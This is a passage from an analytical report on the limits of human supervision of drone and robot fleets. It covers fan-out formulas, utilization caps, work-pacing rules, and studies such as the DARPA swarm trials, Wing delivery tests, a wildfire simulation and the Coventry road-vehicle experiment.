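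Waiting due to late noticing averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for queues and 82 seconds for working out solutions. Late noticing accounted for 63 percent of all waiting in the easier sessions and 72 percent in the harder ones.

Including the waits cut the predicted fan-out in the harder sessions by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the software. The smallest reduction, 36 percent, was with the version that armed and fired by itself.

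Unexpectedly, participants using the version with recommendations became absorbed in smoothing out future busy periods, and a change that removed one conflict sometimes created another. They lost track of their four drones, and Cummings and Mitchell conclude that participants were not controlling them effectively. A cap on required work would not have prevented this, because the participants chose to spend their time on the schedule.

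With only three people per version, the exact percentages are uncertain. The researchers also recorded an operator as noticing late whenever a drone needed help and the operator was inactive, so they would have counted someone who was thinking hard without touching the controls as unaware.

### Why the correction and the cap can count delay twice

A 70 percent cap reduces every estimate of fan-out, the number of drones one operator can supervise, by 30 percent before rounding, however good the display is. The correction for waiting depends on the control station, so clearer alerts could allow a larger fleet by helping the operator notice sooner when a drone needs attention.

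In the running example, a 36 percent reduction lowers the fan-out from 9 to 5.8, which corresponds to an average wait of 14 seconds per request. A 67 percent reduction lowers it to just under 3, which corresponds to an average wait of 61 seconds.

If the average wait is 20 seconds, the corrected fan-out is 160 ÷ 40 + 1, or 5 drones. Applying the 70 percent cap gives 3.5, which rounds down to 3. Three drones take up only a third of the operator's time, less than half of the supposed limit.

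If the designer chose 70 percent to keep queues short or prevent late noticing, they have now reduced the fleet twice for the same delay. Using both adjustments makes sense only if the spare 30 percent is for something else, such as emergencies or work that the log doesn't record.

The correction by itself is also somewhat pessimistic. While one drone waits in the queue, the operator is working on another, so the formula counts some minutes twice, as waiting for one drone and as interaction for the other. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as a conservative upper limit rather than an exact prediction. They also measured the waits with four drones, and the waits would be different for a larger or smaller fleet.

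Treating busy time and waiting as separate requirements is safer. The designer can estimate both for each fleet size, preferably by simulation, and choose the largest fleet that meets both requirements. If the busy-time limit allows six drones and the waiting limit allows five, the fleet should have five.

### What the averages leave out

Crandall, Cummings and Nehme argue in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems* that neglect time and interaction time are useful but don't give enough information to predict how a team will behave. Their simulation uses logs of real sessions to model how a vehicle's situation changes while the operator deals with it and while the operator leaves it alone, how long the operator takes to pick the next vehicle, and which one they pick.

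The simulation was tested against a search-and-rescue experiment with 64 participants, apparently the one used in Nehme's thesis. It closely reproduced the number of objects that participants without decision support collected, but slightly overestimated how many vehicles they lost when they supervised six or eight.

The experiment also shows why a single number for capacity can be misleading. Participants with six vehicles collected more objects than those with four, but they also left more vehicles in the building when time ran out. Whether six is better than four depends on the cost of a vehicle, which fan-out doesn't include.

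Researchers still use the simple formula as a starting point. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) used fan-out theory to calculate a fleet size for simulated building inspections, then tested six pilots with 5, 10 and 15 drones. The pilots' awareness of the drones' condition averaged 0.86 out of 1 with five drones and 0.63 with ten.

### Using the limit to pace work

A fleet-size limit is set before the mission starts, but software can also calculate the operator's utilization during the mission and slow the supply of tasks. *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* gives a rule for doing this. In its example, a drone surveys four areas, and the operator uses the evidence it sends back to decide whether anything is wrong in each one.

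The software keeps a running value of utilization, u, which changes at this rate:

du/dt = (a − u) ÷ τ

Here a is 1 while the operator is working and 0 while idle, and τ sets how quickly past work stops counting. If τ is 300 seconds, work done five minutes ago counts about 37 percent as much as work just finished. This avoids the sudden changes of a fixed averaging window, which counts a busy minute fully until it leaves the window.

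During a pause of δ seconds, a is 0 and u shrinks to u·e^(−δ/τ). If the software wants to bring utilization down to a target, u_opt, the pause has to last:

δ = τ ln(u ÷ u_opt)

Suppose τ is 300 seconds, the software intervenes when utilization reaches 80 percent, and the target is 65 percent. The pause is 300 × ln(0.80 ÷ 0.65), or about 62 seconds.

If more work is always waiting, the operator then works continuously for 168 seconds before getting back to 80 percent. Each cycle of work and rest lasts 230 seconds, so the operator is busy about 73 percent of the time. A designer who wants a long-run average of 70 percent would need slightly lower settings.

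The live threshold should also be higher than the limit used to choose the fleet size. An operator who is busy 67 percent of the time on average will often exceed 67 percent in any given few minutes, so a threshold at that level would keep interrupting normal work.

Pauses delay the drones. In the example with six drones, about two new requests would arrive during a 62-second pause. That does little harm if the drones can circle safely, but a real system would have to let urgent requests through. The operator would also have to accept the pause and rest, since the software would record someone searching the map for problems as idle even though they were still working.

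*Structural Properties of Optimal Fidelity Selection Policies for Human-in-the-loop Queues* (2022) describes another way to control the load, in which software recommends how carefully the operator should do each task. More careful work takes longer on average, so recommending less care could shorten a queue without a pause, although the checks would presumably be less thorough.

### What supports the chosen optimum?

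Pacing work can increase output only if people slow down when they are too busy. Savla and Frazzoli, in *Dynamical Queue-based Task Management Policies for Human Operators*, illustrate this with a U-shaped curve for the time a task takes, in seconds:

service time = 229u² − 267u + 99

On this curve, a task takes 21 seconds at 58 percent utilization, 24 seconds at 70 percent and 61 seconds at 100 percent. An operator who never stops would finish one task every 61 seconds. If the software releases a new task only when utilization is below about 66 percent, the operator finishes one every 34 seconds, despite being idle a third of the time.

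The best threshold for output is above 58 percent, where each task is quickest, because the extra rest needed to get down to 58 percent would cost more time than it saved. (The 66 percent figure applies when τ is much longer than a task.)

This is the closest the pacing research comes to deriving a limit near 70 percent, but the result depends entirely on the curve. Output at 60 or 70 percent is within 4 percent of the maximum, so the result doesn't identify a precise optimum. Savla and Frazzoli describe the evidence for their model as a "loose experimental justification" and cite their 2008 conference work with Nehme and Temple.

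Related designs use curves with different low points:

| Design | Utilization at which the operator is quickest | Settings in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Savla and Frazzoli | 58% | Release tasks below about 66% for the highest output |
| Srivastava, Surana and Bullo, in *Adaptive Attention Allocation in Human-Robot Systems* | 50% | Keep utilization between 50% and 90% |
| *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* | 59% | Pause above 85% and return to 70% |

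The last row is inconsistent. *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* defines the target as the utilization at which the delay before starting a task is shortest. That is 59 percent on the paper's own curve, but its example uses 70 percent without explaining the difference. As printed, the curve also gives a slightly negative delay between about 53 and 65 percent utilization, so it can't accurately describe people in that range.

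The paper cites Frazzoli and Savla's *A Dynamical Queue Approach to Intelligent Task Management for Human Operators* as experimental validation of a curve of this general kind. But evidence that people are slower at both extremes would not show that 70 percent is the best target, or that the best target for judging surveillance images also suits redirecting drones.

The example in *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* is a computer simulation, and the paper lists testing the method in an experiment as future work. A useful experiment would give operators the same tasks with and without pauses, at targets of 60, 70 and 80 percent, and compare their errors, their output and how long the drones waited.

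## Have operators of large drone and robot fleets reached the limit?

Studies with the largest fleets don't show whether operators reach a limit at 70 percent utilization, because they estimated workload or tested awareness instead of logging busy time. The results do show that the number of vehicles is a poor measure of how hard the job is. Pilots in one simulation had no measurable trouble with an average of 76 delivery drones. In another, pilots with only four firefighting aircraft did worse when they had to avoid other traffic.

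*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes field trials run by DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of pilots employed by the drone-delivery company Wing. Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* describes the more recent firefighting simulation. Julie Adams, a computer scientist at Oregon State, led or co-led all three projects, so they are not independent. A separate group ran the Coventry experiment on automated road vehicles.

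| | Vehicles for one operator | What the vehicles did alone | What the operator did | Workload measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA swarm | 81 to 93 real robots on the main days, plus 30 to 125 simulated ones | Planned routes, avoided obstacles, returned to base | Launched mission plans, assigned tasks, freed blocked robots | Estimate from body sensors, voice and noise |
| Wing | About 29 or 76 simulated drones in flight, on average | Made whole deliveries | Watched for crewed aircraft and bad weather, paused departures | Estimate from body and eye sensors, and ratings |
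| Wildfire | 4 simulated aircraft | Flew planned routes | Gave commands, answered the radio, avoided other aircraft | Body and eye sensors, and ratings |
| Coventry | 3 to 9 simulated road vehicles | Drove themselves | Watched, and passed problems to someone else | Perceived workload |

### One commander and about a hundred robots

In November 2021, a team led by Raytheon BBN took its swarm of small drones and wheeled robots to an army urban training site at Fort Campbell. The robots searched the buildings for printed tags that stood for people, hazards and clues, and then tried to find and secure an important target. Some tags disabled robots that came too close.

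The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and seldom needed to direct robots one at a time. The commander could launch dozens of them with a plan prepared in advance. For a new task, the commander could choose a building and let the software pick suitable robots nearby. On the day official visitors watched, the opening plan contained eight tasks, and 74 different robots set out during the first 35 minutes.

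"One person" here means one person at the controls. Other team members changed batteries, watched for danger, revived disabled drones and told the commander which tasks to issue. Many of the robots were disabled, blocked or waiting, so they weren't all working at once.

Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's workload every five seconds. Neural networks converted heart rate, breathing, posture, voice and background noise into scores for mental, physical, speaking and listening workload. The commander couldn't wear an eye tracker with the headset, so the researchers took visual workload from an existing model of a person supervising a single aircraft. They combined the five workload estimates on a scale from 0 to 100 and counted 60 or more as overload.

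Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1 percent) reached overload. These amounted to about 31 minutes in 17 hours and occurred in eight of the twelve sessions. The longest continuous period of overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds.

### What a score of 60 means

A sensor score of 60 doesn't mean that the commander was busy 60 percent of the time, because the score can rise with the commander's heart rate even when there is nothing to do. A commander who calmly picked robots from a list for ten minutes would have a utilization of 100 percent but might score 45, which is lower than a nervous commander could score while idle before a launch.

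Something like this seems to have happened on the visitors' day. At the start of the session, the commander's physical workload came out at 61, although the commander wasn't moving enough to explain it. The researchers attribute the high figure to stress. Later in the session, the overall score stayed above 60 for more than three and a half minutes. When asked during that time, the commander gave ratings that averaged 39 out of 100.

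Fleet size doesn't explain the overload well. One commander was overloaded in 9.5 percent of estimates during a session with 26 simulated robots, but in only 0.5 percent during a session three days later with up to 93 real ones. This comparison is imperfect because the team had no speech recordings from the earlier day and used a typical value from the model instead. Still, the other commander's record supports the same conclusion. The longest overload came while that commander was trying to give tasks to 30 simulated robots and the communication network kept failing. Half an hour later, with more than 100 simulated robots at work, the scores were mostly normal. A reliable network would have helped this commander more than a cap on the number of robots.

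### Did overload hurt performance?

Adams and colleagues report that the commanders completed their missions, but they don't compare the commanders' speed or mistakes during overload with those at other times. Mission success is too coarse a measure to replace that comparison, because a commander could overlook several robots for four minutes and still find the target an hour later, and a mission could fail because of the wind or the network even if the commander worked well.

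One commander recalled feeling "red lined" when the software could not be trusted to choose the robots, while the other did not recall overload affecting performance. On one occasion, the first commander had to pick out the simulated drones by hand, knowing that launching a real one by mistake could endanger the safety crew. The researchers give the session of 13 November as an example of this problem, but the sensors registered overload in only about 2 percent of estimates that day. The sensors may therefore have missed some of what the commander found hardest.

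Hand-picking would also show up in a busy-time log, because each task takes longer to set up. The published charts show how many tasks the system issued each minute, but not how long the commander spent preparing each one, so they can't be used to calculate utilization.

The trials covered in Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* support the claim that two experts could each direct a swarm of roughly this size with a support crew around them. The university's answer of "Absolutely" to whether one person can supervise such a swarm goes further than that. Both commanders had helped develop the system, so a newly trained soldier might do much worse. The researchers who evaluated the system also belonged to the team that built it.

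### Seventy-six delivery drones

A Wing drone takes off, delivers its package and returns without instructions from the pilot. The pilot's main decision is whether to pause new departures because a crewed aircraft is too close or the weather has turned bad. Pilots can also order drones to land immediately, but the experiment did not include this.

Six pilots from Wing each supervised two one-hour sessions of simulated deliveries around Dallas and Fort Worth. On average, about 29 drones were in the air in the first session and 76 in the second. In each session, a crewed aircraft approached, then two more, and finally the weather worsened.

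Estimated workload averaged about 29 out of 100 with either fleet and never came near the overload score of 60. The pilots' own ratings were slightly lower with the larger fleet.

A computer model of the job had predicted much more strain, although the researchers expected the measured workload to be substantially lower than its predictions. The model used a formula in which each extra drone adds less work than the one before:

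workload = a(1 + 0.5 ln n)

Here n is the number of drones, a is the workload of watching one, and ln is the natural logarithm. Going from 29 drones to 76 raises the result by 18 percent, whereas a model that added the same amount for every drone would multiply it by 2.6. Even with this slower growth, the full model predicted average scores of 78 for the smaller fleet and 92 for the larger one, both well into the overload range.

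The formula probably failed because it assumes that the pilot scans the drones. When the pilots looked at their displays, they spent 71 percent of the time on the one that showed crewed aircraft and 24 percent on Wing's own display. Launching more drones did not increase the number of crewed aircraft, so it added little to what the pilots were watching.

Adams and colleagues therefore argue that the ratio of people to drones is a poor guide to workload when the drones can handle unexpected events by themselves. In the conversion formula, almost all of these pilots' work would be in the fixed part, which doesn't depend on the number of drones. *Workload Modeling for 1:N UAS Delivery Operations* (2025) also questions whether the ratio drives workload in highly autonomous systems.

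### How busy were the Wing pilots?

The study did not calculate utilization, but its other measurements show how much the result would depend on the definition. Pilots clicked on something, adjusted a display, checked a document or asked a question an average of 263 times in the session with fewer drones and 206 times in the one with more. The study doesn't give the duration of each action, but if each took three seconds, utilization would be 22 percent with the smaller fleet and 17 percent with the larger.

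Pilots spent about 78 percent of the gaze time recorded by the eye tracker looking at the displays with the smaller fleet, and 82 percent with the larger. They were therefore over a 70 percent limit with either fleet if looking counts as work. If only actions count, they were far below the limit and became less busy as the fleet grew.

### The weather change that pilots missed

The pilots answered between 93 and 96 percent of questions about the situation correctly, but the questions were easy. For most of the session, the researchers accepted any aircraft on the screen as the answer to one of the three questions, and "no" was the right answer to the other two. A pilot who noticed nothing unusual and always gave those answers would have got at least 14 of the 18 questions (78 percent) in each session right.

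Noticing a change in the weather was a better test. A new weather report meant the pilots should pause deliveries. In the session with the smaller fleet, about two minutes after the report appeared, four of the six pilots gave an answer that the researchers marked wrong, generally because the pilots had not yet reacted. Three were still wrong three and a half minutes later.

The pilots did better in the session with 76 drones, but they all did that session second and had learned that bad weather might come. Practice could also have hidden some extra difficulty caused by the larger fleet.

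The clearest lapse in the study happened with fewer drones and a low estimated workload. It resembles the delays in noticing that Cummings and Mitchell measured with four drones, and possibly the drifting attention of people with too little to do. Limiting these pilots to 70 percent utilization wouldn't have helped, but a sound announcing the new weather report might have.

### How far does the Wing result extend?

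According to the study's summary, the results "debunk the traditional theory" that more drones make pilots perform worse. Six pilots are too few to support such a broad conclusion, and although the experiment found no difference in performance, it could easily have missed a modest one. The larger fleet also averaged 90 drones in the first week of testing but 62 in the second, and the researchers could not identify why.

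The drones' reliability matters more. The test events were crewed aircraft and weather, which affect the whole operation, rather than faults in individual drones. If one drone in 50 needs two minutes of help each hour, a fleet of 76 creates about three minutes of work per hour. If every drone needs that help, the same fleet creates 152 minutes of work per hour, which is more than one pilot can do.

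In the building-inspection study by Xu and colleagues, where pilots' awareness fell as the fleet grew, the chance of navigation errors rose in proportion to the number of drones. The pilots also had to launch drones after charging, change their routes and sometimes fly them by hand. Fleet size is a reasonable guide to workload in that kind of job because each drone adds problems for the pilot to handle.

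The Universities Space Research Association funded the Wing study. Wing supplied the pilots, the simulator and the training site, and its staff triggered the crewed-aircraft encounters. Wing would benefit if regulators let each pilot supervise more drones. A test by a group without ties to Wing would be more convincing, though these ties aren't a reason to reject the measurements.

The researchers designed the study as a baseline for a second phase, in which they planned to vary factors they expected to make the job harder, such as the size and variety of the area and the density of drones in it. They do not appear to have published results from that phase by early December 2026. The second phase would be a stronger test of their argument, because they had predicted from the start that the number of drones would have little effect in the first.

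### Four aircraft over a wildfire

The Oregon State group has since tested a more demanding job, funded by the same association. Each certified pilot supervised four large simulated aircraft that dropped water or fire retardant on a wildfire. An "air boss" radioed instructions. The pilot had to select the right aircraft, send the command and reply, while listening to the crews of other aircraft in the area. There was no control tower, so the pilot also had to keep the four aircraft clear of the others.

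According to Oregon State University, the pilots supervised the four aircraft successfully even in complex situations, but their performance declined when they had to avoid other aircraft. It was worst when two of these entered the airspace at the same time from distant places. The university's October 2025 account gives no figures for the decline or for how busy the pilots were.

In the Wing sessions, by contrast, a single crewed aircraft raised estimated workload only slightly, and workload with two did not differ reliably from that in routine periods. A Wing pilot had to watch the crewed aircraft and decide whether to pause departures, whereas a wildfire pilot had to change an aircraft's route, possibly while receiving an instruction that needed a quick reply. The contrast shows why a fleet size that is safe in one job can't be assumed safe in another. It doesn't show that four aircraft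 are always harder to supervise than 76, because the two studies used different tasks and perhaps different performance measures.

Average utilization might not show the wildfire pilots' problem either. Suppose changing a route for an intruding aircraft takes 20 seconds and answering an instruction by radio takes 15. If two aircraft intrude just as an instruction arrives, the pilot has 55 seconds of work, and the job done last waits at least 35 seconds. Over a 20-minute mission, those 55 seconds add less than 5 percentage points to utilization.

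### Watching road vehicles

In the Coventry experiment described earlier, participants only watched the vehicles, and someone else intervened. Their awareness was best with five vehicles, so five is a cautious recommendation for steady work.

With only three vehicles to watch, participants tended to micromanage. They often misjudged which situations needed a person and handed over control when they didn't have to.

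These handovers take up someone else's time. Suppose a remote operator receives ten justified requests an hour and spends three minutes on each, so utilization is 50 percent. Four needless requests of the same length each hour would raise it to 70 percent. A supervisor with too little work could therefore push a colleague to the limit.

A monitoring limit is the number of vehicles a person can follow, and a busy-time limit is the share of the person's time that tasks can take. Neither can replace the other, because the Coventry participants' busy time would have been about the same with three vehicles as with nine, whether or not watching counts as work.

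A person who both watches and intervenes has to stay within both limits. Suppose someone supervises five vehicles, and each needs one minute of help every 15 minutes. Helping takes up a third of the supervisor's time, well below 70 percent. But while the supervisor helps one vehicle, nobody watches the other four, and this adds up to 20 minutes in every hour. Five vehicles could therefore be too many for this supervisor, even if they would be a good number for someone who only monitors.

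Innovate UK, a government funding agency, paid for the experiment through a project on automated transport links around Coventry and Solihull. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* lists this funding as a possible competing interest and states that the agency had no part in the research. The experiment simulated vehicles in a suburb, so its numbers may not apply to aircraft, which move in three dimensions and can't stop at the kerb.

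### Do rules or military requirements limit busy time?

Section 107.35 of the US rules for small drones, known as Part 107, forbids one person from operating several drones at once. Section 107.205 lists this ban among the rules that the FAA can waive. *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements for Multi UAS Components*, from ASSURE, a research centre sponsored by the FAA, describes the ban as a constraint on both commercial and public-safety work.

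The ban applies to the number of aircraft, regardless of how busy the pilot is. Without a waiver, a pilot may fly one difficult drone that keeps them fully occupied but not two that need almost no attention. The number of drones a waiver allows wouldn't by itself show whether anyone had estimated the pilot's busy time.

The FAA is also preparing rules, called Part 108, for drones that fly beyond the pilot's sight. Badgi (2026), in *Beyond Line of Sight*, thinks the proposal could make such flights routine for deliveries, inspections and emergency services. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the final version was still under federal review on 3 December 2026. Its requirements for a pilot with several drones are therefore not yet settled.

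Military ratios are mostly starting points or ambitions. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) cites DARPA for a baseline of at least one operator per vehicle. This describes how armed forces have worked and doesn't show that one vehicle is all a person can manage. At the other extreme, another team in the DARPA swarm programme set out to test whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles (*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, 2023).

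Grosvenor and colleagues also describe coordinating simulated teams of 200 aircraft with software they developed at the company MSBAI. Such a simulation can show that the aircraft work together, but not that a person would notice a coordination failure in time. Firm operator-to-drone requirements from 2025 or 2026 are hard to find in public documents, and some may be classified.

The US ban, the military baseline and the 150-vehicle target are all defined by the number of vehicles, not by how busy the operator is. A utilization limit can't be inferred from a ratio of operators to drones, because the same ratio can produce very different workloads. An operator with eight drones that each need 20 seconds of attention every three minutes is busy 89 percent of the time. If each drone needs 20 seconds of attention only every 800 seconds, the operator is busy 20 percent of the time.
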